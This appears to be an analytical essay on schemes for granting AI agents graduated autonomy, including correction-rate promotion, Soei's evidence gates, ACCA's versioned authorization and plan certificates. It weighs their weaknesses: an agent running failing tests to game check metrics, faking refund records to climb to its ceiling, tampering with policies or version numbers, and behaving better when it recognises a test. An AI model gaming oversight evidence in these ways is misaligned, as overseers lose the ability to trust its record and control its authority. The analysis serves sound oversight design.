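Evidence for promotion comes mainly from the correction rate, the share of recent outputs that a person had to correct. After the observation stage, each promotion has these conditions:

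- the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier, where a window is a fixed number of outputs
- the rate is no higher than a set limit
- enough outputs pass a quality score, if the organisation has a validated one
- a person authorises the promotion, and the system records it

Suppose each window is 100 refunds and the limit is 5%. If reviewers correct 12 refunds in the first window, then 9, 6 and 4 in the next three, the latest rate of 4% meets the first two conditions. The agent is now eligible for new authority, but it gets none until a manager agrees.

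Under the first condition, an agent that needed no corrections in any window could never qualify, because it hasn't improved, although an agent that began badly could. Meeting the condition is also weak evidence of improvement, since an agent with a steady 4% correction rate would do so by chance about 43% of the time. It would be simpler to drop this condition and require more evidence that the rate is low.

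A low correction rate may also mean that the reviewer is no longer checking carefully. Suppose the agent gets 10% of refunds wrong. A reviewer who catches nine in ten of these mistakes produces a correction rate of 9%. If the reviewer gets tired and catches only four in ten, the rate falls to 4% and the agent qualifies without having improved. Weber and Taneja recognise this danger and recommend monitoring reviewers and occasionally planting known errors.

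The system automatically moves a skill back to a lower stage if the correction rate gets too high or if new requests look too different from the ones the agent has handled. To regain the higher stage, the agent must meet the conditions again and get a new authorisation. But people seldom check an agent that acts alone, so the retailer would have to keep reviewing a random sample of its work to get a meaningful correction rate.

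Rare failures are a problem for both promotion and demotion. A mistake that occurs once in 1,000 refunds has a 90% chance of not appearing in a window of 100. If it does appear, it adds one percentage point to the correction rate, whether it is a misspelt name or a $50,000 payment to a fraudster. Weber and Taneja use a rate so that ordinary variation doesn't repeatedly promote and demote the agent. A separate rule could demote the agent after any single error above a certain severity.

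Their small pilot measured the quality of written answers but did not test the promotion rule. It used 40 to 60 prompts in each part, and a second AI model scored the answers on criteria such as whether they gave a realistic next step. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system learned a professional's methods. It fell to 0.930 on unfamiliar topics and returned to 0.957 when the system switched to another way of generating answers. These results suggest that software can detect a modest decline in quality, at least as another model judges it.

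Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, propose five levels of autonomy for coding agents, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. An agent gets a level for a class of task when its scorecard meets the evidence gate, and loses the level automatically if later results fall short.

Khan and Kumar K S, who work at Intel, studied 45 sessions in which one developer used a coding agent between April and October 2026. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without an independent check after the last edit. The agent also marked 322 to-do items complete after editing, but no check had run since the edit in 186 of these cases, so 42% of its claims to have finished had some independent support. The researchers propose a minimum of 95% for the level at which agents build on one another's work.

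This measure would be easy to game, because the prototype records that a check ran but not whether the code passed. An agent could run a failing test after every edit and score 100%. Fixing this is first on Khan and Kumar K S's list of improvements. The measurement is also too imprecise for a 95% gate. In a blind audit of 30 episodes that the software had labelled as checked, one label was wrong. With so few episodes, the true share of wrong labels could be as high as about 15%.

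Of the two rules, only Soei's turns a test score directly into permission. In the Digital Apprentice, a score makes the agent eligible for promotion and a person takes responsibility for promoting it, much as a federal official accepts the risk of a government system. Under Soei's rule, someone also makes a decision, but does so when setting the gate. Khan and Kumar K S leave enforcement to a separate layer of software they haven't built, so an organisation could still require a signature there.

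A gate fixed in advance stops a manager under pressure from approving an agent that failed, and it treats agents with the same results alike. It suits work in which mistakes do little harm and the tests closely resemble the job. But it cannot account for anything its designers left out. If the retailer has just lost the clerk who handled disputed refunds, the agent's scorecard stays the same, although the retailer can no longer correct mistakes as easily. A person can take this into account, which is the main reason to involve one. If the manager approves every eligible agent, the result is the same as under Soei's rule.

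### Authority that changes with conditions

Promotion rules mostly respond to how well the agent has performed. In November 2026 Shajari proposed Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), a system that also responds to changes in the agent's environment. For example, a market disruption can leave a trading agent's old test results valid but no longer relevant.

ACCA works out an agent's current authority in four steps:

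1. It checks whether each piece of evidence is valid, meaning genuine and in date, and whether it is applicable, meaning that it covers the agent and conditions as they are now.
2. Evidence that passes both checks can support claims, for example that a model is reliable enough to trade alone.
3. A policy determines how much authority those claims justify.
4. A ceiling set by the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for, limits the result.

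In symbols,

A_now = F(A_max, X, E, C, P), with A_now ≤ A_max

Here A_max is the ceiling, X is the current state of the agent and its surroundings, E is the valid and applicable evidence, C is the set of supported claims and P is the policy. Authority has many parts, including the permitted actions, the amounts and the need for human approval, so "≤" means that the current authority is no more permissive than the ceiling in any part.

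The separate test of applicability works well for the refund agent. After the manager's change, the laboratory's certificate would still be valid but no longer applicable, so ACCA could withhold authority for the larger payments without anyone cancelling the certificate.

Shajari's main test gives a trading agent a ceiling of $30,000 per order. In normal market conditions, the evidence and policy allow it to place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. The market then enters conditions that the evaluation didn't cover, so the evidence no longer supports the claim that the agent can safely trade alone. The limit falls to $1,000 and live trading stops. The agent can still propose orders for a simulated account, but a person has to approve them. When the market returns to normal, the evidence applies again and the agent regains its authority.

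An agent may lose the authority for an order while the order is still waiting to be sent. ACCA therefore numbers each version of an agent's authority and attaches the number to every order it approves. Suppose ACCA approves an $8,000 order under version 41, and the order goes into a queue. Before the order is sent, the market changes, the limit drops to $1,000 and version 42 takes effect, all without anyone editing the policy or cancelling the agent's password. The software that controls the connection to the broker then refuses the order because version 41 is out of date.

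An $800 order approved under version 41 would also be refused, even though it is below the new limit. The system would have to reconsider it under version 42, which might require a person's approval. This causes some unnecessary refusals, but the software that checks orders at the broker can simply compare version numbers instead of working out which old approvals are still valid. A higher version number means that the authority has changed, not necessarily that it has increased.

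ACCA could use a second number for approvals of particular orders. If a compliance officer then withdrew clearance for one $8,000 order, that order would need a new decision, but the agent's general $10,000 limit would stay in place. The prototype doesn't yet include the second number.

### What the tests covered

The prototype allowed a permitted share order but refused an options order outside the agent's scope and a type of trade nobody had authorised. The agent's authority shrank when Shajari replaced the model with one that had less evidence behind it, but changing the dashboard's colour theme had no effect. In the test of outdated approvals, which used versions 1 and 2, the prototype stopped the order before it reached the broker.

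All these tests involved trading with a simulated broker. With a real one, the agent's authority could change in the short interval between the last check and the broker's acceptance of the order. To close that gap completely, the broker would have to check the version as part of accepting the order, or an equivalent lock would have to cover both steps. In the tests, the agent lost and regained authority but never gained more authority than it had at the start. The results are good evidence that the software follows its rules in the cases Shajari chose, but they don't yet provide any evidence that the rules would reduce trading losses.

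Another test applied two policies to the same evidence after the market changed. The cautious policy cut the limit to $1,000, ended live trading and required a person to approve proposals. The more tolerant one let the agent keep trading live on its own with a $5,000 limit. Both results were consistent with the evidence, which can't determine how much loss is acceptable.

Whoever writes the policy therefore has a lot of power. Investors trading their own money can reasonably choose for themselves, but when an agent manages other people's pensions or decides their benefits, the people who gain from faster work shouldn't set the thresholds alone. ACCA's policy can combine rules from the principal, the organisation, a regulator and the owner of whatever the agent acts on, but people still have to decide whose rule prevails.

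| Question | Autonomy certificate | ExxonMobil's levels | Digital Apprentice | Soei | ACCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the finding? | An outside body | Company reviewers | People who correct the agent's work | Automated tests and records | Evaluators and monitoring software |
| Who grants the permission? | The deployer | The company | A named person | Whoever sets the gate, in advance | The principal sets a ceiling; policy decides below it |
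| What evidence links the two? | Tests of how much the agent involves its user | A capability rating and a risk review | The correction rate and any quality score | Independent checks of finished work | Evidence that is both valid and applicable |
| What happens when the system or its use changes? | The developer applies for renewal | The company can choose another level | Unfamiliar requests can trigger demotion | New tests can trigger demotion | Software recalculates the agent's authority |
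| Who can withdraw the permission? | The deployer | The company | The system, automatically | The system, automatically | The system, automatically, or the principal |

### Evidence the agent can influence

If a good record brings more authority, an agent could gain authority by falsifying its record. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), which Shajari considers the closest parallel to ACCA, therefore treats an evidence gate as a way to improve reliability and relies on a fixed ceiling for security. The user's grant sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, a starting level at or below it, and a rule for what counts as evidence. The agent can move up to the ceiling on good evidence, but only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling itself.

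Suppose the refund agent starts with a limit of $50 and a ceiling of $200, and it fakes 600 perfect refunds. Its limit can rise to $200 but no further. The retailer should therefore choose a ceiling it could afford if all the later evidence turned out to be false. As with a payment mandate, the ceiling should limit the total as well as each payment.

ACCA works only if the agent can't change the policy, tamper with the version numbers or bypass the checkpoint. Shajari didn't test it against someone who forges or hides evidence. The safest evidence comes from sources outside the agent's control, such as protected logs, hidden tests and the broker's own records. Even then, ACCA can respond only to changes that its monitors detect. If a price feed fails and no monitor reports it, the version number stays the same and old approvals still count as current.

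Evidence can also mislead without being forged if a model behaves better because it recognises a test, as may have happened in the Mythos 5 replays. Such results would be genuine, recent and from the right conditions, so they would pass both of ACCA's checks. Shajari acknowledges this and suggests also requiring that the evidence represent how the agent will behave when it has real authority.

That condition would be hard to establish. One approach is to give the agent small amounts of real authority and watch what it does, since $50 refunds to real customers are more representative than invented ones. But the agent might still behave differently once it can issue $5,000 refunds.

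### The price of fresh evidence

Recalculating an agent's authority takes almost no time. ACCA's engine took about 3.6 microseconds in a benchmark that used a security-operations set-up instead of the trading one. Replacing evidence that no longer applies takes much more work.

Suppose the retailer repeats the laboratory's 300-refund test whenever the model changes. If a person needs ten minutes to check each refund, the test takes 50 hours. If the supplier updates the model every month, the retailer would spend 600 hours a year checking one agent in one setting. An autonomy certificate could require a similar amount of work, because it covers a specific configuration and environment.

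The retailer could reduce the agent's authority until the tests are finished. But if the tests take a week each month, the agent spends almost a quarter of its time under closer supervision. The retailer might then put off updates, including ones that fix security flaws.

ACCA tries to limit the retesting by recording what each piece of evidence depends on. Replacing the model would reopen the evaluation of the old model's decisions, but not necessarily a test of the payment service. This works only if the record is complete. Boeing's engineers could have recorded that increasing MCAS's authority meant rechecking its response-time assumption, but a system like ACCA couldn't have found that link if nobody had entered it.

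Limits enforced outside the agent need less retesting. If the payment service rejects every refund above $100, the retailer doesn't need to run 300 new trials of that limit whenever the model changes. The retailer still has to test whether the agent chooses the right refunds up to $100.

### Certificates that carry permission

*No Certificate, No Execution* (Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi, 2026) proposes certifying each plan before it runs, instead of certifying the agent. The agent submits its intended steps, along with its evidence and any approvals. A separate checker certifies the plan, rejects it or refers it to a stronger check, such as human review. Other software carries out only certified plans and must stop, undo its work or ask for help if events depart from the plan.

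This method can catch steps that are harmless individually but not together. A policy might allow five queries to a protected database within a certain period, so a sixth would violate the policy even if the agent had permission to make each query. A checker could similarly stop the refund agent from sending one customer eleven $90 refunds, each below a $100 limit.

Liu Yanglet and colleagues prove that a forbidden plan can't run under this arrangement. The proof is short because it assumes that the checker never certifies a forbidden plan, which is difficult to ensure in practice. A badly written policy can also permit a bad plan. The method suits a routine payment better than an investigation of an unfamiliar fault, where the agent can't list its later steps until it has seen the results of the first ones, so it would need a new certificate at each stage.

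A certificate could also limit a platform's right to refuse an agent. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) considers agents that use a person's existing account on a shopping site or other platform. Under its proposal, the platform couldn't refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but could still block uncertified agents. Even a certified agent would need permission from the account holder, who could revoke it at any time.

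Zhang and Xu use an economic model to argue for certification. If platforms can exclude any agent, users and developers have less reason to invest in useful ones. If users can bring in any agent, they may impose privacy and security risks on the platform and other people. Certification does better than either arrangement in their simulations, but they chose the figures to illustrate the argument and don't present them as estimates for any real platform.

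Existing assurances, such as ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and Visa's agent signatures, don't state how much an agent may do alone. Feng and colleagues compare their proposal most closely to web security, where the internet company Cloudflare offers certificates to websites that meet basic configuration requirements. Browsers check these certificates automatically, and software could check agents' certificates in the same way. A valid web certificate helps protect the connection to an online shop, but it doesn't show that the shop will deliver the goods.

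ExxonMobil's scheme is closer to a working system for deciding how much autonomy to allow. The company had already run its general AI review process for two years, with trained risk advisers and a project-tracking dashboard, when Zheng and colleagues described adding the autonomy levels. ExxonMobil assesses its agents and grants their permissions itself, and it issues no certificate that another company could rely on.
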